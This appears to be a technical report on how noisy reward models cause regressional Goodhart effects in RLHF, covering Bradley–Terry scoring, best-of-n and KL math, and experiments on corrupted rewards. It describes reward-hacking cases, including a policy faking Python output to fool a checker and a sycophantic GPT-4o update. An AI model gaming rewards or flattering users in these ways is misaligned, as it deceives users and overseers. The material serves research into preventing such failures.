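# Regressional Goodhart effects from noisy rewards in reinforcement learning from human feedback

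## Reward models, how they are optimised against, and Goodhart's law

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. Developers use it because the qualities they want, such as helpfulness or tact, are hard to write down as a rule but fairly easy to recognise when two answers are side by side. People compare answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and expresses its predictions as scores. The language model then trains to write answers that score highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the method as a central framework for aligning language models with human preferences, although some newer methods skip the separate reward model or replace it with rewards that a program can check.

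A reward model is an estimate, so it scores some answers too high and others too low. These errors matter little until someone optimises against the scores. Training for high scores favours good answers, but also answers that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this second effect regressional Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and disagree about how much damage it can do on its own.

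### From comparisons to a score

OpenAI researchers developed the standard recipe. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to a wide range of instructions, producing the InstructGPT models. Ouyang and colleagues started with GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next piece of text in a large body of writing. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The fine-tuned model is the starting policy, π₀. A policy here is a language model viewed as a probability distribution, which assigns some probability to every possible answer y for each prompt x.

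People then compare outputs. Stiennon and colleagues showed people two summaries of the same post and asked for the better one. Ouyang and colleagues asked for a ranking of between four and nine answers, which is quicker per comparison, since a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. Liu and colleagues give a typical pair from a public dataset, in which two models were asked who the South African president is. One model's answer was "Jacob Zuma". The other's was Cyril Ramaphosa, with a note that political positions can change and a suggestion to check a recent source. The annotator preferred the second. The label doesn't record how much better the second answer was, or whether the annotator preferred it for its accuracy, its length or its cautious tone.

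To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Each answer has a score U, and the chance that a person prefers answer a to answer b depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(U(x, a) − U(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The reward model itself is normally a language model whose last layer developers have swapped for one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over the comparisons:

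loss = −log σ(U(x, y_w) − U(x, y_l)).

Here y_w is the answer the person preferred and y_l the one they rejected. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred answer one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below. Minimising the loss means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

These formulas use only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every score would not change any predicted choice, so the comparisons cannot determine where zero lies, and developers have to choose it. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier application of the method in which people picked the best of four answers, rescaled the scores to mean 0 and variance 1.

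### Two ways of optimising against the score

The first way is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's weights. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (typically proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) makes high-scoring answers more probable through many small updates. In its usual form the objective is to choose the policy π that maximises

E[U(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

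The first term is the average score of the answers that π writes. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which measures how far π has moved from the starting policy:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))], averaged over answers y that π writes.

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as π puts more weight on answers that π₀ rarely produces. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and the constant β sets how many points of reward are subtracted per nat. Stiennon and colleagues included the penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those the reward model saw in training. Ouyang and colleagues kept it to limit overoptimisation, which is defined below.

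This objective has an exact solution, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, write as

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(U(x, y) / β).

The ideal optimiser multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. With β = 0.5, one extra point makes an answer about 7.4 times as probable relative to other answers. The factor is the same whether the extra point reflects a better answer or an error in the reward model. PPO only approximates this solution, but it uses the same scores.

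The second way, best-of-n, draws n answers from the policy without changing its weights and returns the one with the highest score. This requires generating n times as many answers as the user sees. The method is crude but can be competitive. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that for WebGPT, a question-answering model that browsed the web, best-of-64 outperformed the version trained with reinforcement learning.

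Best-of-n also has a convenient formula for how far it moves the policy:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The derivation replaces each answer's score with its rank u among all the answers the policy might give, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. For an ordinary draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the highest of n draws, its density is n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) over best-of-n draws, which equals log n + (n − 1)·E[log u]. Since E[log u] = −1/n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

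For n = 100, the KL divergence is log 100 − 0.99 ≈ 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats. Drawing answers until one lands in a set with probability p under π₀ moves the policy by −log p nats, so 3.6 nats corresponds to accepting about one answer in 37. The divergence grows slowly with n. OpenAI estimates that reaching 10 nats requires an n of around 60,000, so developers who want stronger optimisation turn to reinforcement learning. The two methods also produce different amounts of improvement per nat, so KL divergence is more reliable for comparing amounts of optimisation within one method than between the two.

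Strictly, the formula is an upper bound. Beirami and colleagues show this with a model that can give only two answers, each with probability one half. However large n is, best-of-n can at most return the better answer every time, which gives a KL divergence from the original model of only log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The formula is accurate when each answer is so improbable that n draws rarely contain the same one twice, which is usually true unless answers are very short. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves the bound in a more general setting and finds that it is exact when scores vary continuously and no two answers share a score.

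Mroueh also bounds how much the average score can rise at a given KL distance from the starting policy. If extreme scores under the starting policy are no more common than in a bell curve with standard deviation s, the rise is at most s·√(2·KL). At 3.6 nats this is about 2.7 standard deviations, and best-of-100 on an exact bell curve achieves about 2.5. The bound applies to the reward model's score and doesn't show how much of the gain is an improvement in the answers.

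### True reward, proxy reward and error

Call the reward model's score U the proxy reward. The true reward, V, is how good an answer really is by the standard that the developers want training to serve. The error, ε, is the difference between them, so that

U = V + ε.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use the same letters U and V, with X for the error. The equation assumes nothing, since it holds by definition for any reward model, good or useless. All the substance lies in how ε varies from answer to answer and whether it has anything to do with V. (Because comparisons leave the zero point open, the size of ε means something only once U and V share a zero and a scale. A common choice is to make the starting policy's average answer worth zero on both.)

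Suppose that one answer has V = 1.0 and ε = −0.2, while another has V = 0.6 and ε = 0.7. Their proxy rewards, U = V + ε, are 0.8 and 1.3. Best-of-2 returns the second answer because of its larger error, even though its V is lower. Over many such choices, the winners tend to have both higher V and higher ε than average. Kwa and colleagues therefore describe optimisation of U as a mixture of wanted optimisation of V and unwanted optimisation of ε. The joint distribution of V and ε determines how V changes as optimisation pressure increases.

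Noise here means error in the reward model's score that is statistically independent of the true reward across answers, so knowing how good an answer is does not help predict the error in its score. A reward model normally gives the same answer the same score each time, so this error usually stays fixed for a given answer.

Overoptimisation is further optimisation that raises the proxy reward U while the true reward V falls. This is a stronger condition than disappointment, in which V rises but by less than U. Stiennon and colleagues observed overoptimisation early on. They trained a series of summarisers against one reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's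 preferences.

In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy earns more proxy reward even on new prompts, but the higher reward no longer reflects progress towards the goal. Lambert's example is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and withdrew three days later because the model would endorse almost anything a user said. Its training had included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Offline tests looked good and trial users preferred the new version, although some expert testers had said that it felt off. The episode shows that a proxy can fail in a deployed product, but not how much of the failure came from noise.

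Measuring V by repeatedly asking people is expensive, so much of the evidence comes from a synthetic design. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stands in for people, and its score counts as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels, then optimised against the proxies while tracking the gold score. This design makes V exactly measurable, but it leaves out any gap between what labels reward and what people want, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

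### Goodhart's law and its variants

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, Goodhart remarked that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither wording explains why the measure fails. Scott Garrabrant proposed that Goodhart's law covers at least four different mechanisms, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) set them out more formally. Applied to reward models, they are as follows.

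- Regressional Goodhart: selecting on a noisy proxy also selects for the noise, so the true reward falls short of what the proxy predicts.
- Extremal Goodhart: optimisation reaches unusual answers, where the relation between proxy and true reward that held for ordinary answers no longer holds.
- Causal Goodhart: the proxy relies on a feature that goes with quality but does not produce it, so raising the feature does not raise quality.
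- Adversarial Goodhart: an agent with aims of its own manipulates the measure on purpose.

This report does not discuss adversarial Goodhart further because it depends on the optimised system's goals, which are a separate subject. Gao and colleagues also excluded it, reasoning that their models were too weak to attempt it.

Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart the simplest of the four kinds and the most fundamental, because it affects every inexact measure. There are three views on how much harm it does. The first is that noise makes optimisation less efficient, but a higher proxy reward still means a higher true reward on average. The second is that noise alone can cancel the gains if very large errors are common enough. The third is that noise is mostly a distraction, and that the observed falls in true reward come from extremal and causal failures, in which the error depends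 systematically on the kind of answer. All three accept that U = V + ε and that ε is never zero everywhere. They differ on what kind of error learned rewards have, which is an empirical question.

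## Where the noise in a learned reward comes from

Part of a reward model's error comes from its training comparisons, because people who see the same two answers often prefer different ones. Citing three earlier studies, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) put typical agreement between annotators at 60–75% in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

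These agreement rates are easy to misread as accuracy. Suppose that one answer in each pair really is better, and that each annotator independently picks it with probability q. Two annotators are then both right or both wrong with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 75% implies q ≈ 0.85, and agreement of 60% implies q ≈ 0.72, so between 15% and 28% of the labels would be wrong. Coste and colleagues mislabelled 25% of their training data to imitate disagreement, which on this model corresponds to agreement of about 63%, near the bottom of the range. Real disagreement doesn't always fit this model. Some pairs are nearly tied, and sometimes two people want different things, in which case it isn't clear what a wrong label would be.

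With unlimited comparisons, purely accidental mistakes would do little harm. If annotators accidentally pick the wrong answer in a fraction f of cases, an answer that 95% of people prefer wins f + (1 − 2f) × 95% of comparisons. For f = 0.25 that is 72.5%, and the answer's lead in reward under the Bradley–Terry model shrinks from about three points to about one. The better answer still scores higher as long as f is below one half.

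Comparisons are limited, however. Suppose one answer leads another by one point, so that 73% of people prefer it. Ten comparisons of that pair would estimate the lead with a standard error of about 0.7 points, and a thousand would reduce the error to 0.07. Developers rarely collect even ten, and rely on the reward model to pool evidence across similar answers. Liu and colleagues describe the simplest case, in which the underlying language model turns a prompt and answer into a list of numbers, its internal features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. A model the size of LLaMA 7B has 4,096 such features, so 40,000 comparisons amount to about ten per weight. If two features nearly always rise and fall together in the training answers, the data can't determine how much weight each should get. Their weights then depend partly on the random seed of training, which sets the initial weights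 and the order of the examples.

### A feature that is half clarity

Better labels would not remove every error, because the features themselves can be impure. Take an invented example in which the true reward V is simply an answer's clarity, C. The reward model has no feature for clarity alone. Its "clarity" feature F is half clarity and half an irrelevant habit of wording, H, such as opening paragraphs with "Put simply":

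F = ½C + ½H.

Suppose that across the starting policy's answers C and H are independent, follow the same distribution and average zero. Annotators prefer clearer answers, and clearer answers have a higher F on average, so training gives F a positive weight. With a weight of 2, the proxy reward is U = C + H. Since V = C, the error ε is exactly H. (Another positive weight would stretch the scale but rank the answers identically.)

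For example, one answer might have C = 1.0 and H = −0.4, so F = 0.3 and U = 0.6. Another might have C = 0.2 and H = 1.2, so F = 0.7 and U = 1.4. The reward model scores the second higher, although it is much less clear. By symmetry, answers with U = 2 have an average clarity of 1 and an average habit of 1, so on average half of their apparent quality comes from wording.

H counts as noise because it is independent of clarity, but it is also a stable property of the text, so a policy can learn to produce more of it. For example, learning to open every paragraph with "Put simply" is probably easier than learning to write clearly.

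### Label noise, fixed error and fresh randomness

Researchers use "noise" to mean three things. Label noise is wrong labels in the training data, which affect a finished reward model's scores only through the errors it learned from them. Fixed error is the part of a finished reward model's error that stays the same each time it scores a given answer. Fresh randomness is the part that changes each time. An ordinary reward model has essentially none, but an AI judge (a language model prompted to grade answers) has some if it samples its verdicts, so the same essay might get 7 one time and 8 the next.

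When both fixed error and fresh randomness are present, the error splits into two parts:

ε = b(x, y) + ξ,

where b is the fixed error for that prompt and answer, and ξ is a new draw each time, with mean zero for every answer.

Best-of-n usually scores each answer only once, so a high ξ can get an answer selected as easily as a high b. Scoring each answer m times and averaging the scores would divide the variance of ξ by m but leave b unchanged.

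Reinforcement learning maximises expected reward, so the optimal policy depends on the fixed error b but not on the random error ξ. Because ξ averages zero for every answer, the expected proxy reward is E[V] + E[b] for any policy, and the optimal policy is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp((V + b)/β). An answer with a large b gets the same undeserved bonus every time it is scored. The randomness in ξ makes individual updates less reliable, so training needs more samples. But an answer that scored well by luck will tend to score lower next time, and later updates reverse the mistake.

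The policy can get that bonus without repeating an answer word for word. In the clarity example, the bonus comes with a habit that works on any prompt. An error that stayed fixed for each answer but varied unpredictably between near-identical answers would be much harder to exploit.

### Experiments with randomly corrupted rewards

Most experiments on this point use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a mathematical answer against a key or runs code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Researchers know the correct reward and can corrupt it at a chosen rate. The usual algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

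Random flips of a 0-or-1 reward are not quite zero-mean noise, since a wrong answer can only gain from a flip and a right one can only lose. If the checker accepts wrong answers at rate ρ⁺ and rejects right ones at rate ρ⁻, the expected reward is

ρ⁺ + J·V, where J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

Subtracting the group average removes the constant ρ⁺, so what remains is the correct signal shrunk by J. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this does to p, the probability of a wrong answer:

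dp/dt = −η · (J/s) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and s the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, p falls towards zero, only more slowly than with a clean reward; at J = 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps. At J = 0 nothing improves, and below zero the policy gets worse. The theory treats errors as fresh randomness with set odds. Rad and colleagues found the predicted turning point at J = 0 when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python under synthetic noise.

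El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, found that reward noise can also lower final accuracy when it is redrawn at each scoring. They randomly and independently flipped the reward of each answer while training small open Qwen and Llama models on school-level maths problems. Final accuracy, measured with a clean checker, was as follows.

| Wrong answers accepted / right answers rejected | J | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B |
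|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0 | 74.3% | 65.7% |
| 5% / 15% | 0.8 | 71.1% | 60.1% |
| 10% / 20% | 0.7 | 69.4% | 59.8% |
| 20% / 30% | 0.5 | 65.9% | 53.0% |
| 30% / 40% | 0.3 | 62.2% | 50.2% |
| 40% / 50% | 0.1 | 48.4% | 35.0% |

El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, with a KL penalty, training on flipped rewards settles at a lower accuracy however long it runs, because the flips in effect multiply the reward by J. With β unchanged, this is equivalent to raising the penalty to β/J, so J = 0.5 effectively doubles it. In the version of GRPO behind these figures, their proposed correction amounts to dividing the reward by J. At the 20%/30% setting, it brought the Qwen model back up to 70.6%, recovering just over half of the loss. It also raised the Llama model to 68.5%, above its clean result, so the smaller reward scale can't be the full explanation. J alone doesn't predict the size of the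 loss either. On a harder maths benchmark, flips at 30%/40% lowered one Llama model's score by 0.2 points and one Qwen model's by 27.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, report much smaller losses, also from freshly drawn noise. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems. With some probability, they inverted all the test results for a group of answers together, and they redrew this corruption each time a problem recurred. The average score stayed within one percentage point of clean training at corruption rates up to 20% and was 2.0 points lower at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, with the 95% interval at 20% running from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. The score dropped substantially at rates of 40% and above.

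Inverting the rewards of a whole group may be a mild form of corruption. It reverses the training signal from that group, so at corruption rate p the average signal still points in the right direction, with 1 − 2p of its original strength. Flipping the rewards of single answers instead scrambles the ranking within the group. In Plesner and colleagues' runs at a 10% corruption rate, the best score was 0.891 with whole-group flips and 0.864 with single-answer flips, compared with 0.900 for clean training, though the single-answer figure rests on only two runs.

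Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) report the most striking tolerance of reward noise in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. For 40% of questions, they flipped the rewards of all four answers together, and Qwen-2.5-7B still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of maths problems. It reached 75.9% with clean rewards, and training collapsed at a flip rate of 50%. This noise, too, was effectively fresh at each step, because each batch had 128 problems from a pool of 57,000 and no question needed to recur within the 150 steps plotted.

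But 5% is a misleading baseline. In the same paper, the model reached 70.2% when it was rewarded only for using phrases such as "First I need to", with no check on the answer. Checking answers therefore added less than six points to the peak, and flipping 40% of the rewards removed nearly four of those points. Llama-3.1-8B also tolerated noise much less well. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and noted that 44 of the 46 that train a policy use a Qwen model. One of those studies improved a maths-specialised Qwen model by 21 points with random rewards. Researchers still dispute this effect, and it largely failed to carry over to other model families.

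Errors that stay the same have more varied effects. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that random flips are unrealistic because a rule-based checker makes the same mistake every time. They instead put wrong answers into the answer key, using mistakes that a Qwen model had made. The wrong answers stayed the same in all three passes through the data, so this label noise acted as fixed error. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was wrong.

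In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared fresh random errors with fixed errors on the same task of adding and subtracting decimals. Randomly flipping the checker's verdict on 20% or 50% of either right or wrong answers mostly just delayed learning. They then made the checker accept any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy stopped improving early, at 64% accuracy. When it was "python", the policy learned to write imitation code with made-up outputs, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean checker. Each question appeared only once in training, so the policy exploited the error by carrying a pattern from one question to the next.

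Fixed error doesn't always grow in this way. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained models against programming tests with naturally occurring gaps that let some faulty programs pass every time. The gaps inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but the share of reward going to faulty programs did not grow over 800 steps, and accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed. A bug that one problem's tests miss probably does little to help a model pass the tests for other problems.

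All these checkers give a reward of 0 or 1, or count passed tests, whereas a reward model trained on human preferences gives a continuous score. Lv and colleagues come closest to that case. They trained reward models on judgements of helpfulness, then used versions with 85%, 75% and 65% accuracy to train the same starting policy on open-ended questions. Each reward model's errors are fixed, so it always gives the same response the same score. The policy trained with the 85% model beat the one trained with the 75% model by a net margin of only 4% of comparisons, but the 65% model produced a much worse policy. The runs lasted 200 steps, so they show how much error a short optimisation can tolerate, but not whether the better reward models would still produce good policies in a longer one.

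## The view that noise weakens optimisation but does not reverse it

Whether a longer run would keep improving the answers depends on how good the answers with very high proxy rewards really are. If the true reward V and the error ε are independent and both normally distributed, a higher proxy reward U always means a higher true reward on average, however extreme the score. This case is the main support for the view that noise only makes optimisation less efficient.

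### When both parts of the score are normal

Choose the zero points so that V and ε both average zero across the starting policy's answers, and define

k = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(ε)).

This is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in quality. Because V and ε are independent, Cov(V, U) = Var(V) and Var(U) = Var(V) + Var(ε). The quantity V − kU therefore has no covariance with U:

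Cov(V − kU, U) = Var(V) − k · (Var(V) + Var(ε)) = 0.

Zero covariance doesn't generally make two quantities independent, but it does when they are jointly normal, as these are. Knowing U therefore gives no information about V − kU, which averages zero at every value of U. It follows that

E[V | U = u] = k·u = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(ε)).

Gao and colleagues prove this identity in an appendix, and show that it also holds approximately when V is normal and the error is small and bounded, whatever its shape. If V and ε both have variance 1, then k is one half, so answers with a proxy reward of 4 have an average true reward of 2, and answers with a proxy reward of 8 have an average of 4. The average true reward keeps rising with the proxy reward, even though the gap between them widens.

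Best-of-n chooses by U alone, so the winner's average true reward is k times its average proxy reward. Let m be the average of the highest of n draws from a normal distribution with variance 1. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists m as 2.51 for n = 100. For larger n, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula that works up to 100 million draws, and m is about 3.85 for n = 10,000. With both variances equal to 1, U has a standard deviation of √2, so the winner's proxy reward averages √2·m. Its true reward averages half of that, or about 0.71m, compared with m under a perfect reward model.

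| Average for the winning answer | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 3.55 | 5.45 |
| True reward | 1.77 | 2.72 |
| True reward with a perfect reward model | 2.51 | 3.85 |

At both values of n, the noisy reward model yields 71% of the possible gain. In general the fraction is √k, which is also the correlation between U and V. The loss looks larger when measured in draws, since best-of-100 with this reward model does about as well as best-of-16 with a perfect one, and matching a perfect best-of-100 would take roughly 3,000 draws. A developer with enough compute for 3,000 draws can still match it, and on this view the only reason to stop is the compute required.

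The same holds for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The ideal policy's factor exp(U/β) splits into exp(V/β) · exp(ε/β). Since V and ε are independent, each factor acts on its own part of the score, raising the average true reward from zero to Var(V)/β and the average error from zero to Var(ε)/β. With both variances equal to 1 and β = 0.5, each average is 2. A perfect reward model used with the same β would also bring the average true reward to 2, so the noise has not made the answers worse, but it has raised the KL divergence from 2 nats to 4. Lowering β would raise the true reward further.

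*Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization* (2022), a paper on picking the best of many noisily measured options, notes that if the errors are normal with equal variance, the expected true value rises with the observed score, whatever the distribution of V. The important assumption is therefore that the errors are normal. One argument for this assumption is that a reward model may make many small, unrelated mistakes across thousands of features, and the sum of many such mistakes tends towards a normal distribution. However, this tendency is strongest in the middle of the distribution, and hard optimisation selects from the far end, where the sum can look quite different. If the errors aren't normal, the expected true value may not keep rising with the score.

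### Disappointment and lost value

Noise causes two problems in the table above. One is disappointment, the amount by which the winner's proxy reward exceeds its true reward, which averages 1.77 points at n = 100. The other is lost value, the amount by which the winner's true reward falls short of that of the answer a perfect reward model would rank highest, which averages 0.73 points at the same n. Both grow with n, to 2.72 and 1.13 points at n = 10,000, even though the winner's average true reward keeps rising.

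In decision analysis, Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, considered a manager who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their examples and gives a short proof that the chosen option's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the option that is truly best. Because the estimates are unbiased, the best option's estimate equals its true value on average, and that true value is at least as high as the chosen option's.

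In the simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and their estimates have normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, and with ten options it averages 1.54. All of this is disappointment, but no value is lost because every option is equally good.

Disappointment and lost value can also move in opposite directions. If the three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the manager picks the best one 73% of the time and average disappointment falls to 0.54. (The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.) But a wrong choice now loses one or two points, so lost value rises from zero to at least 0.27.

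When all the options share the same error, the chosen one may fall short of its score, but no value is lost because the ranking is unchanged. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the extreme case of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. This proxy scores every answer wrongly but ranks them all correctly, so best-of-n against it cannot make the answers worse. Similarly, a reward model that overrates every answer to a particular prompt by the same amount does not affect the choice among those answers.

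### What shrinkage can and cannot fix

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use Bayes' rule to combine each noisy estimate with a prior belief about how good the options tend to be. This pulls high estimates down towards the average, which statisticians call shrinkage. In the normal case, the adjusted score is k·U. The winner of best-of-100 then has an adjusted score of 1.77 instead of 3.55, which matches its true reward on average. Selection no longer causes disappointment, because k·U is the average true reward of answers that score U, even at the very high scores that selection favours.

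But multiplying every score by the same k cannot change which answer scores highest, so the lost value is still 0.73. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, halving the scores has the same effect as doubling β. The policy moves less far from its starting point but still favours the same answers in the same order.

Shrinkage changes the winner only when some scores are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum post about Smith and Winkler's paper, illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. The label on the first box gives its exact contents, 50 coins. Each of the other nine labels is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. All nine of these boxes contain 45 coins, but the highest label among them is 60. Someone who goes by the labels gets five fewer coins than someone who discounts the noisy labels enough to pick the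 first box.

The calculation replaces the single k with a separate factor for each option, Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(ε_i)), where Var(ε_i) is the error variance for option i. The noisier a score is, the larger the share of its distance from the average it loses. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on improving prompts by trial and error, applies this to measured gains in accuracy. The true gains from different prompt changes had an estimated standard deviation of 1.88 percentage points, while the typical measurement error was 3.05 points, so a change measured with that much error keeps a little over a quarter of its apparent advantage over the average change.

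Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations*, prove that when noise levels differ, picking the highest estimate can be arbitrarily bad compared with the best possible rule. This weakens the reassuring view, since a reward model is probably less accurate on kinds of answers that were rare in its training data. An ordinary reward model also can't correct for these differences, because it outputs a single score with no estimate of the noise in it. Ben-Haim raises the same practical problem about the Bayesian remedy in general, asking where the necessary probability distributions would come from.

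### The experiment of Gao and colleagues

Under the normal model, the average proxy reward at the ideal policy for a given KL divergence is the standard deviation of U times √(2·KL), and the average true reward is k times that. Researchers can test this by plotting both averages against the square root of the KL divergence, which should give straight lines. With both variances equal to 1, the proxy line has a slope of 2 and the true line a slope of 1. Best-of-n should give nearly straight lines.

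Gao and colleagues ran the founding experiment on this question in 2022. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each of the smaller proxies, using best-of-n and PPO, and measured the true reward with their 6-billion-parameter gold model. Most PPO runs had no KL penalty, because adding one widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

The gold score rose at first and later fell. Writing d for √KL, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted the average gold score:

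best-of-n: V = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: V = d · (α − β·log d).

The constants α and β are fitted separately for each method and reward model, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty. When β is zero, both formulas give the straight line of the normal model. When β is positive, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve bends more gradually and peaks where log d = α/β − 1. Its formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds for very light optimisation, but the alternatives they tried fitted worse.

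Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the extrapolated curves matched the new results well, so the downward bend is probably not an accident of curve-fitting.

The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less regular. For example, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, slightly above the sponge.

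### Reading α and β as kinds of Goodhart effect

Under the identity for normal noise, the true reward cannot fall, so Gao and colleagues conclude that their results must involve either noise that breaks the identity's assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect. The proxy score rises roughly in a straight line with d, and α is the slope that the gold score would have without the bend. They suggest that the gap between these two slopes is the amount of regressional Goodhart, and that β comes mostly from extremal Goodhart, as the policy moves towards answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

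On this reading, noise weakens optimisation without reversing it, but noise is only part of the error. The normal model explains why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but not why the gold score eventually falls.

The labels in this experiment contained no random errors, because the gold model always preferred the answer it scored higher. (Gao and colleagues also tried drawing the labels at random according to the gold model's confidence, which gave noisier results.) The proxies' errors therefore came from limited data, limited size and chance variation in training. So perfectly consistent labelling would not be enough to prevent overoptimisation. The experiment can't show how much human inconsistency would worsen the curves.

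The slope gap is also an unreliable measure of regressional Goodhart, because it depends on the units of the proxy. Doubling all the proxy scores would double the proxy's slope without changing which responses best-of-n chooses. Gao and colleagues rescaled each proxy after the experiments to match the gold model's preference probabilities as closely as possible. This convention is sensible, but a different one would have produced a different gap. They also report finding no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, which for best-of-n are slightly curved rather than linear.

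In the terms used above, the gap measures disappointment. Lost value would be easier to interpret and could be estimated from α alone. In these experiments the gold scores have a variance of 1, so under the normal model a perfect reward model would have an α of about √2, or 1.41, and a noisy one would have 1.41·√k.

In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that Goodhart effects might not separate neatly into two terms. Gao's team replied that they could cleanly separate the part of regressional Goodhart that comes from noise satisfying the assumptions of their proof, but agreed that the rest was "a bit blurry". The objection seems right for both constants, even though the formulas fit the curves well. Gao and colleagues expect causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in their data, so a low α need not mean a lot of noise. And since their proof covers only some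 distributions of noise, other kinds of noise could contribute to β.

### A more direct test of the normal model

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested the normal model by using it to link two things that researchers can measure separately. One is a reward model's accuracy, meaning how often it picks the better of two answers. The other is the ratio of true to proxy reward after optimisation, which should equal k. If V and ε are normal and independent, the accuracy is

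½ + arcsin(√k) / π.

An accuracy of 75% corresponds to k = 0.5, the case of equal variances in the examples above. An accuracy of 65% implies that k is about 0.21, and 85% implies about 0.79. Fairly small differences in accuracy should therefore produce large differences in how much of the predicted reward is real.

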